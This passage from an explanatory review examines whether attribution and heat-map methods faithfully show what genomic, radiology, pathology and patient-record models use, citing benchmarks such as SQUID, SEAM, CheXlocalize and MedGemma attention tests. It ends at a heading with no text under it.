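A saturation assay measures the same three changes at each position that in silico mutagenesis scores, so the two can go side by side. Here is a made-up column for a position where the original base is A:

| Change | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| A to G | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| A to T | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The usual summary is the Pearson correlation,

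r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

where p is a predicted effect, m is a measured one, and p̄ and m̄ are their averages. For this column r is 0.94. In practice researchers calculate it over every change in the element.

Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the correlation. If the model had predicted +0.4, +0.7 and +1.0, r would still be 0.94, even though all three predictions would be increases in activity. Researchers therefore need to check the direction of effects separately.

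Comparing attributions with measured mutation effects tests the network and the attribution method together. The in silico mutagenesis score for a single mutation is the network's response to it, so any disagreement with the measurement must come from the network, the assay, or a mismatch between the quantity the network predicts and the one the assay measures. With gradient saliency, the disagreement may also come from the attribution method.

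An attribution score can match a mutation's measured effect even when both the network and the attribution method are wrong. Suppose a mutation has no effect in cells, but the network predicts a large drop and the attribution method gives the mutation a score of zero. The score matches the assay only because it doesn't reflect the network's prediction. Researchers can detect this by comparing the attribution with the network's response to the mutation as well as with the assay.

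### Inserting a motif into many sequences

A mutation's effect depends on the surrounding sequence, so one attribution map may not show what a motif usually does. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, proposed measuring a motif's average effect instead. The procedure is:

1. Choose a pattern and a position for it.
2. Generate many background sequences, for example by shuffling real ones.
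3. Run the network on each background with and without the pattern.
4. Average the differences.

As a formula,

importance = (1/N) × Σ [f − f]

where N is the number of backgrounds. Because the researcher decides which sequences receive the pattern, this works like a randomised trial performed on the network. It can also tell apart the two rules of the two-motif example, if the researcher inserts each motif alone and then both.

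Koo and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind short pieces of RNA. They used 1,000 backgrounds of 41 bases each. For the protein RBFOX1, the six-base pattern with the largest effect was UGCAUG, the protein's known motif. They changed single bases in the motif and compared the effects on the prediction with laboratory measurements of how tightly RBFOX1 binds the same variants. The two correlated significantly (p = 0.0015). Adding second and third copies of the motif raised the prediction by roughly equal amounts, unless the copies were very close together.

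The average can hide that a motif works only in certain contexts. The protein VTS1 prefers its motif in the loop of a folded RNA hairpin. Koo and colleagues therefore designed backgrounds that fold into hairpins, and found that the network's scores were higher with the motif in the loop than in the stem.

The method also found that G and C bases near one end of the RNA raised the predictions for nearly every protein. Koo and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that several steps in the experiment could have caused it. Such a widespread effect seems more likely to come from the experiment than from the proteins. They write that the method measures effects "through the lens of the DNN", so it can accurately describe what the network learned even when that doesn't match the biology. The backgrounds also need to resemble the training data because, as in deletion tests, unfamiliar sequences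 can produce misleading predictions. Koo and colleagues repeated their main analyses with seven kinds of background and got similar results.

### SQUID

Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, introduced SQUID, which explains one sequence by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour around it. It resembles LIME, but its simpler model, or surrogate, allows for the way that biological effects level off. It has three steps:

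1. Make 100,000 copies of the sequence, giving each base a 10 percent chance of changing, and run the network on all of them.
2. Fit the surrogate to the network's predictions.
3. Read the surrogate's parameters as an attribution map.

The surrogate first adds up one effect for the base at each position, and then passes the total through a curve:

φ = θ₀ + Σ θ(position, base)
predicted output = g(φ)

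The curve g can flatten at the top or bottom, and another component describes how widely the network's predictions scatter around it. The curve helps, for example, at a site for the transcription factor AP-1. The site's core is seven bases long (TGAGTCA), so slightly under half of the copies keep it intact (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Almost any two mutations in the core reduce the network's prediction to near the background level, so a third has little further effect, but a linear surrogate would still subtract more for it. For one typical sequence, the linear surrogate explained 58 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, and SQUID explained 86 percent.

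Seitz and colleagues then compared attribution scores with reporter assays of 15 disease-associated elements. They used three networks that predict DNA accessibility, none of them trained on reporter assays. One of the three, Enformer, takes about 200,000 bases as input. The table shows the average correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects.

| Network | Gradient saliency | In silico mutagenesis | Linear surrogate | SQUID |
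|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

SQUID came first for all three, but it can't describe the network's response to a single mutation more faithfully than in silico mutagenesis, which computes that response exactly. SQUID matches the measurements better because it averages over many sequences, which smooths out irregularities in the network that don't reflect biology. Seitz and colleagues say that the surrogate can be more accurate than the network it approximates. The smoothing helps a biologist choose mutations to study, but a developer looking for the network's faults may need to see the irregularities.

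The same caution applies to the other tests of SQUID. It gave more consistent maps for the same motif in different parts of the genome. Its maps also changed less when a network kept training long after its accuracy on held-out data had levelled off. If that extra training changed how the network responds to individual mutations, a faithful map should have changed too.

Using a better network seems to improve the match with measured effects more than using a better explanation method. AlphaGenome's accessibility predictions reached an average correlation of 0.57 on the same benchmark, and a regression combining several of its outputs reached 0.65. The two papers may have scored the benchmark slightly differently, but AlphaGenome improves on Enformer by much more than SQUID improves on in silico mutagenesis. Even a perfect model of accessibility would probably not reach a correlation of 1,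 because the assay measures reporter activity and has some noise.

SQUID can also estimate interactions between pairs of bases. In 50 sequences that each contained two AP-1 sites, mutations in different sites had a negative interaction on average, meaning that breaking both sites did more harm than the sum of the harms from breaking each one alone. The sites were therefore partly redundant, as in the "either suffices" rule. However, the sign of an interaction can depend on the surrogate. For one sequence with three AP-1 sites, SQUID gave a mixture of positive and negative interactions, whereas a surrogate without the curve gave positive interactions between every pair. The number of pairs also limits the method, and the researchers had difficulty fitting sequences longer than about 100 bases.

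### SEAM

A mutation can also change how an element works, for example by turning the binding site of one protein into that of another. The same group designed SEAM to find such changes. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (2025), describe four steps:

1. Make a library of mutated copies, usually 100,000 with a 10 percent mutation rate.
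2. Compute an attribution map for every copy, usually with DeepSHAP.
3. Group similar maps into clusters and average the maps within each one.
4. Find the mutations that distinguish each cluster.

For the last step, SEAM can calculate the entropy of the bases at each position in a cluster:

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

where p(b) is the share of sequences in the cluster with base b. A position that makes no difference keeps the library's mix of 90 percent original and 10 percent other bases, which gives 0.63 bits. If the cluster depends on an intact motif, the motif's bases hardly vary and the entropy is near 0. If it depends on a broken motif, the entropy is higher than 0.63. A position where every sequence has the same new base also has an entropy of 0, so SEAM separately records how often each position differs from the original.

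In one fruit fly enhancer, SEAM found a single mutation that turned an AP-1 site into a site for TTK, a repressor, and greatly reduced the predicted activity. In silico mutagenesis would show the drop but not the new site that explains it. In another cluster, two mutations together moved the AP-1 site three bases along, with little change in predicted activity. These results held under different clustering and attribution methods, but laboratory tests are still needed to confirm what the mutations do in cells.

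SEAM also separates each map into a foreground, which changes when motifs break, and a background, which stays much the same across the library. At the promoter of the PPIF gene (the element next to the gene's start), the background followed the proportion of G and C, and subtracting it made the motifs clearer. This may help with factors such as SP1, where base composition could dominate the map. But the network also used the background, so a map without it is less complete.

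Networks trained on two accessibility experiments, DNase-seq and ATAC-seq, produced very similar backgrounds. Seitz and colleagues take this as a sign that the background reflects biology. The similarity makes it less likely that the background comes from a fault in one experiment, but composition could still predict accessibility without causing it.

### Differences between people

Researchers choose the mutations in a reporter assay, but people also carry natural variants, some of which affect gene activity. A harder test is whether a model can use each person's DNA around a gene to predict who has higher expression.

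Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, tested Enformer on the genomes of 839 people with measured gene expression in the brain. Enformer had been trained on the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. Across genes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with average expression. When the correlation was calculated across people for each gene, the average over 6,825 genes was 0.01. Predictions correlated significantly with expression for 598 genes, but for 195 of them, about a third, the correlation was negative, meaning that people with higher predicted expression tended to have lower actual expression.

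A model can predict which genes are more active than others but not which people have higher activity of a given gene, because activity varies far more between genes than between people. Suppose one gene's activity in three people is 100, 101 and 102, and another's is 10, 11 and 12. A model that predicts 102, 101 and 100 for the first gene and 12, 11 and 10 for the second correctly places the first gene far above the second in every person, but it ranks the people in reverse order for both genes.

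Sasse and colleagues used in silico mutagenesis to trace Enformer's errors to individual variants. Adding up the effects of single variants approximated Enformer's predictions well for 95 percent of the genes examined. In 85 percent of 256 genes, five or fewer "driver" variants accounted for the predicted differences between people. The researchers then compared each driver's predicted direction of effect with its association with expression in the same population. Enformer predicted the wrong direction for nearly all the drivers in genes where it had ranked people's expression backwards. Most of these drivers also lay outside any coherent motif in the attribution map.

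The attributions were therefore reasonably faithful to the model but wrong about the biology, and they were useful because they showed where the model was mistaken. The comparison is imperfect because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. A variant that slightly raises expression may appear to lower it if people usually inherit it with another variant that lowers expression more strongly. This could explain some of the mismatches, but probably not whole genes for which the model tends to predict higher expression in people who have lower expression.

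Other models share Enformer's failure. Huang and colleagues tested four models on 421 people and 3,259 genes, each with at least one known variant associated with expression. Average correlations across genes ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, while those across people centred near zero for every model. The models' predictions often differed on the direction of an effect, but were more consistent on which genes had strong effects. This suggests that the models detect important variants more reliably than they predict their effects. Averaging the four models' predictions helped only slightly.

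Both papers also tested a much simpler approach, PrediXcan, which fits a separate linear model for each gene to data from many people. In the brain data, it made significant predictions for 921 of 1,570 genes, compared with Enformer's 162, and all 921 predictions were in the right direction. PrediXcan can't replace a sequence model, because it can't score a variant absent from its training data. Its success still shows that the DNA near these genes contained information that Enformer missed.

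### Newer models

AlphaGenome predicts whether a variant raises or lowers gene expression better than earlier models do. Avsec and colleagues tested it on natural variants that statistical work had identified as likely causes of expression differences. Given one variant that raises expression and one that lowers it, AlphaGenome ranked them correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Borzoi, an earlier model. When each model kept only enough of its strongest predictions to get 90 percent of the directions right, AlphaGenome covered 41 percent of the variants and Borzoi 19 percent.

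Avsec and colleagues did not test predictions for whole personal genomes, which they call a known weakness of such models. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) tested them for 300 genes, using data from 953 people and up to 50 tissues. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with actual expression in 72 percent of 3,430 gene and tissue combinations, up from 45 percent for Enformer. For the gene CUTALP in the lung, the correlation rose from −0.81 with Enformer to 0.82 with AlphaGenome. These percentages include even tiny positive correlations, and results for one gene in several tissues are not independent. Overall, AlphaGenome still did worse than two standard methods trained on data from individuals, a linear model and a random forest (which combines many decision trees).

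For the gene ABI3, AlphaGenome and the random forest were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.46. In silico mutagenesis gave the highest score to the same variant in both models, but the two models' scores for the other variants differed, and accuracy alone could not show which were right.

Training on personal genomes is one possible remedy. In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) suggest that models trained on the reference genome perform poorly because their training data contains only one version of each stretch of DNA. They trained a model further on individuals' genomes and expression measurements. Shen describes the early gains from this approach as modest but encouraging.

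Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, found that much of the high accuracy reported across genes comes from predicting whether a gene is on or off. They consider predicting individuals' gene expression "far from solved" for disease research, where smaller changes in active genes often matter.

### Height in the UK Biobank

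Some networks predict a trait from a list of a person's variants, each coded as 0, 1 or 2 copies, rather than from DNA sequence. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, tested attributions on networks that predict height from more than half a million variants. The data came from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

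Nobody has a complete list of the variants that affect height, so Reynolds and Pan created 400 artificial ones and defined those as the true variants. They worked backwards from each person's height, y, adjusted for age and sex:

z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) × e

Here e is random noise, and ρ, between 0.018 and 0.070, sets the strength of the association. They then converted z into 0, 1 or 2 copies of the variant. A quarter of the variants were additive, so each copy had a similar effect. Another quarter were dominant, so one copy had the full effect, and another quarter were recessive, so there was an effect only with two copies. The rest formed 50 pairs, and the variants in each pair had an effect only in combination.

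Recall was the share of these variants among the top-scoring 1 percent. To estimate precision, the researchers trained another network with a decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling the values between people:

precision = 1 − (decoys in the top group / real variants in the top group)

For gradient saliency, the top 1 percent contained roughly 900 decoys and 10,800 real variants, which gives a precision of 0.92.

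| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Standard association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported |

DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP scored almost the same as integrated gradients. Gradient saliency was also the most stable across ten separately trained networks, and Reynolds and Pan rated it best overall.

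Part of its lead may come from the baseline used for integrated gradients. That baseline set each variant to its most common value, so integrated gradients scores the variant zero in anyone who has that value, just as it scores a black pixel zero against a black baseline. Averaging the scores over everyone then lowers the ranking of rarer variants, even if the network responds strongly to them, and the artificial variants were fairly rare. Gradient saliency uses no baseline, and the noise that SmoothGrad adds may partly undo the baseline's effect.

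High precision also doesn't mean that the top variants affect height. A variant with no effect on height is still associated with it if people usually inherit it with a causal variant, but its shuffled decoy is not. Differences in ancestry could also create such associations, although Reynolds and Pan reduced this risk by including only participants who identified as white British. The artificial variants avoid this problem because the researchers made them independently of their neighbours.

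Low recall is ambiguous too, because the network may never have learned to use the recessive variants. *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* (2026) describes a deletion test for variants that corrupts high-scoring and low-scoring ones and compares the resulting losses of accuracy. Shuffling the artificial recessive variants and rerunning the height network would similarly show whether their low scores were correct.

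## Do heat maps and feature scores show what medical models used?

A reporter assay can test a DNA sequence directly, but chest radiographs have no equivalent experiment. The closest thing to a correct answer is an outline that a radiologist draws around the disease, and early tests of medical heat maps relied heavily on these outlines. Later studies also hid parts of the image and reran the model. They found that some popular heat maps, especially those made from attention weights, bear little relation to what the model used.

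### Early chest X-ray benchmarks

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight heat-map methods on two large public datasets against four requirements. A heat map should locate the abnormality, change when the network's weights are randomised, look similar after a second training of the same network design (repeatability), and look similar across different designs (reproducibility). They called for more scrutiny of heat maps in medicine and recommended using a network trained to detect or outline the abnormality when the aim is to locate it.

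Of the four requirements, only sensitivity to the weights directly concerns faithfulness. A faithful method can fail the repeatability requirement. If one training run produces a network that uses the lungs and another produces one that uses the hospital marker, faithful maps of the two networks should differ.

The 2022 benchmark that produced CheXlocalize, a public set of radiologists' outlines, compared seven heat map methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to measure how well radiologists agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24 percent worse than the second group's. It did worst on small or irregular findings. It overlapped with the reference better than the second group did on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation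 (lung filled with fluid or other material).

Overlap between a heat map and an expert's outline measures agreement with the expert, not faithfulness, so it can't show whether the explanation method or the network missed a nodule. A radiologist's judgment of a map has the same limitation. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 heat maps from a conventional 3D network and found that 37 marked a slice containing the lesion and none marked the lesion's core. These maps are poor guides to the lesions, but they could still accurately show what the network used if it relied on something else.

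Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested the model more directly by altering the radiographs in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. The alterations cut a commercial prototype's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve by 8.6 percent without affecting its heat maps. Experts had trouble telling which images had been altered, so they would have struggled to notice the problem from either the radiographs or the heat maps.

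### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and writes an answer. Its attention weights from the text to patches of the image are easy to display as a heat map. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether these maps show the evidence the model used to answer.

They tested three versions of MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model: the original, one fine-tuned in five layers and one fine-tuned in all 34. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. Two conventional chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps served as controls.

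One test compared attention maps with radiologists' boxes on 637 cases from PadChest, a public X-ray dataset. A map that is bright over much of the chest will overlap with almost any box, so the researchers also measured overlap with false boxes. The original MedGemma's attention overlapped less with the true box (0.037) than with shifted boxes (0.042), boxes of random size (0.048) or boxes placed far away (0.052).

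Another test used 643 CheXlocalize samples with exact outlines. Fine-tuning all of MedGemma's layers raised the share of maps with their brightest point inside the outline from 7.2 to 42.9 percent. But no map from any vision-language model had more than 22 percent of its total brightness inside the outline.

The remaining test asked what the model used. The researchers divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid, replaced one patch at a time with grey, and recorded

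effect of patch = m(original image) − m(image with patch hidden)

where m is the margin by which the model preferred its answer. They then ranked the patches by attention and by effect and correlated the two rankings. A faithful map should give a clearly positive correlation.

| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Share of attention inside the radiologist's box | Share of effect inside the box |
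|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

(The researchers tested Qwen3-VL on an 8 by 8 grid to save memory.)

MedGemma used the marked region more than its attention suggests, while Qwen3-VL used it less. A fifth of Qwen3-VL's attention fell in the region, but hiding those patches accounted for only 3 percent of the effect. LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so there was almost no use of the image for a heat map to explain.

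Changing the explanation method didn't help. For the MedGemma models, integrated gradients had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 with the absolute size of each patch's effect. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, attention had correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. All of these correlations are weak and their sign depends on the dataset, so it seems safer to conclude that the maps carry little information than that they systematically highlight the wrong places.

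Hiding one patch at a time also has the same weakness as single deletions in the two-motif example. An enlarged heart covers dozens of patches, and if any one of them is enough for the model to reach its answer, each looks unimportant when hidden alone. Filling the hidden patches with something other than grey didn't produce a positive correlation either, and it wouldn't solve this problem.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model failed at least one test while both X-ray classifiers passed all three. This contrast is less secure than it sounds because they give the classifiers' results only for the outlines and, for one classifier, an insertion test. One classifier's maps had their brightest point inside the outline 37.5 percent of the time and 20.9 percent of their brightness there, no better than the fully tuned MedGemma. In the insertion test, the classifier's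 map scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. That gain was statistically clear but no larger than the biggest difference, in either direction, among the vision-language models. Without box and patch-hiding results for the classifiers, it's hard to say how well a good heat map would do on those tests.

Poor attention maps also don't prove that a model isn't using signs of the disease. The attention needed for a map isn't available from CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays, so the researchers hid the area inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box changed the answer margin by 0.57 more than hiding the random region. On PadChest, the difference was 0.04 and could have been chance.

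Other research on these models has used attention as a sign that a model is looking at the evidence. In *PSF-Med* (2026), an earlier paper by Sadanandan and Behzadan, models put 41 percent less attention on the correct region when rewording a question changed their answer. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) found that attention matched marked regions less well on medical images than on everyday photographs. Both results describe where attention falls, which *PSF-Med* warns is an imperfect proxy. The patch-hiding results support that warning. The fully tuned MedGemma changed its answers least when questions were reworded, yet its attention had the most negative correlation with what it used.

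### Heat maps in dense breasts

Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram because it looks white, as many tumours do. If heat maps also get worse in dense breasts, the women whose scans are hardest to read would get the least reliable explanations. Jaheen (2026) examined this in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, using 1,345 mammogram views with a malignant lesion from 751 patients, of which 632 views showed dense breasts.

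He trained three network designs to tell malignant from benign lesions. He split the patients so that the views used to explain each network came only from patients it had not trained on. The area under the curve averaged 0.79 overall, 0.755 in dense breasts and 0.820 in the rest. He then made maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion.

Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within 5 mm of the lesion in 44 percent of dense views and 58 percent of the others. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because a randomly placed point would hit slightly more often in dense breasts. For a measure that takes account of lesion size, Jaheen compared the brightness per pixel inside and outside the lesion:

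lift = log₂ [ (E / A) / ((1 − E) / (1 − A)) ]

where E is the lesion's share of the map's brightness and A is its share of the breast's area. (He also mixed in 1 percent of a uniform map, so that the logarithm stays finite when the lesion gets no brightness.) The median lesion covers 1.3 percent of the breast. If it gets 5 percent of the brightness, the lift is about 2 bits, meaning four times the brightness per pixel of the surrounding tissue. A uniform map has a lift of 0 whatever the lesion's size.

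The table shows how much worse the dense group did. The adjusted figures account for differences such as lesion size, breast size and lesion type.

| Method | Crude gap in lift (bits) | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 (−0.53 to 0.23) |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 (−1.00 to −0.12) |

Most of the change comes from lesion type. In dense breasts, 58.7 percent of malignant lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8 percent in the other group, and maps of calcifications scored much lower than maps of solid lumps. Suppose a method hits 65 percent of lumps and 35 percent of calcifications in every breast. It would hit about 47 percent of lesions in dense breasts and 55 percent in the others, even though density has no effect on the map.

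Whether to adjust for lesion type is debatable. Dense tissue may hide lumps, leaving mostly calcifications for radiologists to find. If so, adjusting for lesion type removes part of density's real effect. Grad-CAM's gap was still −0.51 bits after adjusting only for breast size, view type and a marker of the scanner or site. Patients also receive the unadjusted maps, so the crude gap describes what they would experience.

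Occlusion's remaining gap came largely from one network design, EfficientNet. Jaheen got a better fit to the data by letting the case-mix adjustment differ between methods. With that change, occlusion's gap shrank to −0.24 bits, compared with −0.17 for Grad-CAM and −0.19 for integrated gradients, and none of the three gaps was significant.

He also checked whether lesions stand out less in dense breasts. A filter that highlights small bright spots without using a trained network had a lift 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts. All three heat maps had larger crude gaps, though only occlusion's excess over the filter remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Maps from networks with random weights showed no gap, so image contrast alone probably doesn't explain the heat maps' gaps.

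The classifiers themselves seem to be part of the reason some maps missed the cancer. Jaheen filled in each lesion with surrounding tissue, measured the fall in the malignancy score, and subtracted the average fall caused by filling in similar regions elsewhere in the breast. The result was lower in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. This shows that the classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, but not how often they ignored it altogether. In a separate test, removing the brightest pixels lowered the score more than removing the dimmest in 94 to 99 percent of views. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have faithfully shown that the classifier made little use of it.

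The study used scanned films from one dataset. Every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the results provide no evidence about cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

### Attention on pathology slides

A digital slide of tissue is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into thousands of patches. A pretrained network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a second network combines the lists into one prediction. This approach, called multiple instance learning, uses training labels that apply to whole slides, so nobody has to mark the tumour.

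Many of these models combine the patches with attention weights, which also serve as the usual heat map. In a simple version, which Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) set out in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, the raw score is

z = b + Σₙ aₙ × (w · vₙ)

where aₙ is the attention weight of patch n, vₙ is its list of features, w holds the classifier's weights and b is a constant. The term w · vₙ is the evidence in the patch, which can be positive or negative. A patch contributes its attention multiplied by its evidence, but the heat map shows only the attention.

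Here is a made-up slide with three patches and b = 0. The last column is calculated with the remaining attention weights rescaled to add up to 1.

| Patch | Attention | Evidence | Contribution | Slide's score without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.20 | −1.06 |
| C | 0.1 | −8 | −0.80 | 1.40 |

The full slide scores 0.46. Patch A is brightest on the attention map but contributes almost nothing. Removing it raises the score because B and C then get larger shares. Patch C is the dimmest, yet it holds strong evidence against the diagnosis. A transformer mixes information between patches before computing the final score, so the score can no longer be divided into patch contributions this simply.

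*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) first tested explanations on sets of handwritten digits labelled by known rules. In one task, 4, 6 and 8 counted in favour of a label and 5, 7 and 9 against it. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separating the two kinds of evidence, attention got about 0.45, random scoring got 0.42, and the paper's own version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) got above 0.9. The test compared explanations with the rule behind the data, not with what the networks had learned. The networks had probably learned something close to that rule, because they classified the sets almost perfectly.

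They then ran deletion tests on real slides. These are the areas for a transformer (lower is better).

| Method | Cancer spread to lymph nodes | Type of lung cancer | HPV infection in head and neck cancer | TP53 mutation in lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Each patch alone | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
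| LRP | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Hense and colleagues conclude that attention was unfaithful outside the simple task of finding cancer in lymph nodes. On the TP53 mutation task, though, attention clearly beat a random order and did better than scoring each patch alone. Attention maps can contain useful information about a model even if better methods exist.

Scoring each patch alone means running the model on a slide that contains only that patch. This works when patches contribute independently to the prediction, but can fail badly otherwise. For one head and neck slide, the model gave the whole slide an HPV score close to 0, but gave every patch on its own a score between 0.95 and 0.97.

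A larger benchmark from the same group, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, covered 60 combinations of task, feature extractor and model. The tasks included classification, predicting a number such as a gene's activity, and predicting survival. For each slide, the researchers removed patches from least to most important and then in the opposite order, and took the difference:

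faithfulness = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

They ranked six methods and a random order from 1 (best) to 7 on each slide. Scoring each patch alone had an average rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and the two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was often no better than random, but it was more competitive in classification. LRP was best for transformers. Integrated gradients did far better than in the 2024 tests, which suggests its earlier failure was at least partly due to the models used.

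Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since these models already accept slides with different numbers of patches. This is an advantage over blacking out part of a radiograph, but a slide with only its last few patches of fat or empty stroma (supporting tissue) left is still unlike anything in training. The measure also favours methods that separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it, which attention cannot do. The breast MRI study found a similar advantage for class-specific maps. Penalising attention for this is arguably fair, because a pathologist would want to know whether a bright region raised or lowered the predicted risk.

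In the benchmark, the researchers also showed that heat maps for a model trained to predict a gene's overall activity in a tumour can correlate with measurements of where in the tissue the gene is active. This comparison tests the model and the explanation together, much as reporter assays do for DNA.

Even a faithful ranking of patches doesn't fully explain a prediction. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that highly attended patches may be redundant and may not be enough to reproduce the prediction on their own. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) notes that heat maps don't explain how a model combines evidence from different regions, and proposes measuring how closely the model's behaviour follows readable rules.

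### Scores for patient records

For risk models that use patient records, the usual explanation is a list of SHAP scores for items such as age and blood test results. Unlike a heat map, these scores can't be compared with an outline on an image. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that the faithfulness of SHAP for tissue features depends on how the features are defined and how the background cases are sampled. The same is true for patient records.

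Suppose a model adds one point of risk for each unit of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness, and a patient's lactate is 3. If the explanation compares the patient with all hospital patients, whose lactate averages 1.5, lactate gets a score of +1.5. If it compares the patient with intensive care patients, whose lactate averages 4, the score is −1. Both scores are correct for the same prediction, but a doctor who sees only the second might think the patient's lactate is reassuring.

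Missing tests create another problem, because doctors order tests when they are worried. A model can learn from the fact that a test took place as well as from its result. Consider this made-up rule:

risk score = 0.5 × lactate + 1.0 × tested

where "tested" is 1 if the record contains a lactate result and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the patients had the test, the software fills in missing results with 2, and the average lactate after filling is 2.4. For a patient who was tested and had a normal result of 2, the SHAP scores are

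lactate: 0.5 × (2 − 2.4) = −0.2
tested: 1.0 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.5

A chart that combines the test result and the record of the test under "lactate" would show +0.3, as if a normal result raised the risk. The total is faithful to the model, since the record of the test did raise the score, but it doesn't support any conclusion about lactate in the body. If the chart lists the two items separately, the doctor can at least see that the score rose because a colleague ordered the test.

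Because SHAP fills in features independently, it can also create an impossible record, such as a lactate of 6 for a patient who never had the test. This doesn't distort the scores for the simple sum above, but it can for a network whose inputs interact.

When test results are correlated, feature scores can change even if the predictions don't. Creatinine and urea, for example, both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose one model predicts risk as 2 × creatinine and another as creatinine + urea, with both results measured in standard deviations from the average. For a patient who is 2 above average on each, both models predict 4. SHAP with independent filling gives creatinine and urea scores of 4 and 0 in the first model, and 2 and 2 in the second. If a hospital retrains its model and the formula changes from the first to the second, a doctor might see urea appear among the reasons for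 a patient's risk although nothing about the patient has changed.

These examples show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does in hospitals. A hospital could check its own model by replacing one of a patient's results with the value from another patient whose other results are similar, rerunning the model, and comparing the change in its prediction with the SHAP score. Bilodeau and colleagues did a similar check on networks trained on standard datasets. For a missing test, the hospital could change the entry that records whether the test was done while keeping the filled-in value the same. Retraining the model several times on the same records would reveal whether the listed reasons are stable enough to show a doctor.

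## Can an explanation reveal a shortcut or a wrong prediction?

Explanations have helped researchers discover that some medical networks rely on shortcuts, which are features other than the disease that predict the label in the training data. They have been much less useful for warning a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong. Researchers have rarely identified shortcuts using explanations alone. Tests at other hospitals usually showed that something was wrong, and experiments on the images confirmed the cause.

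### Hospital identity in pneumonia networks

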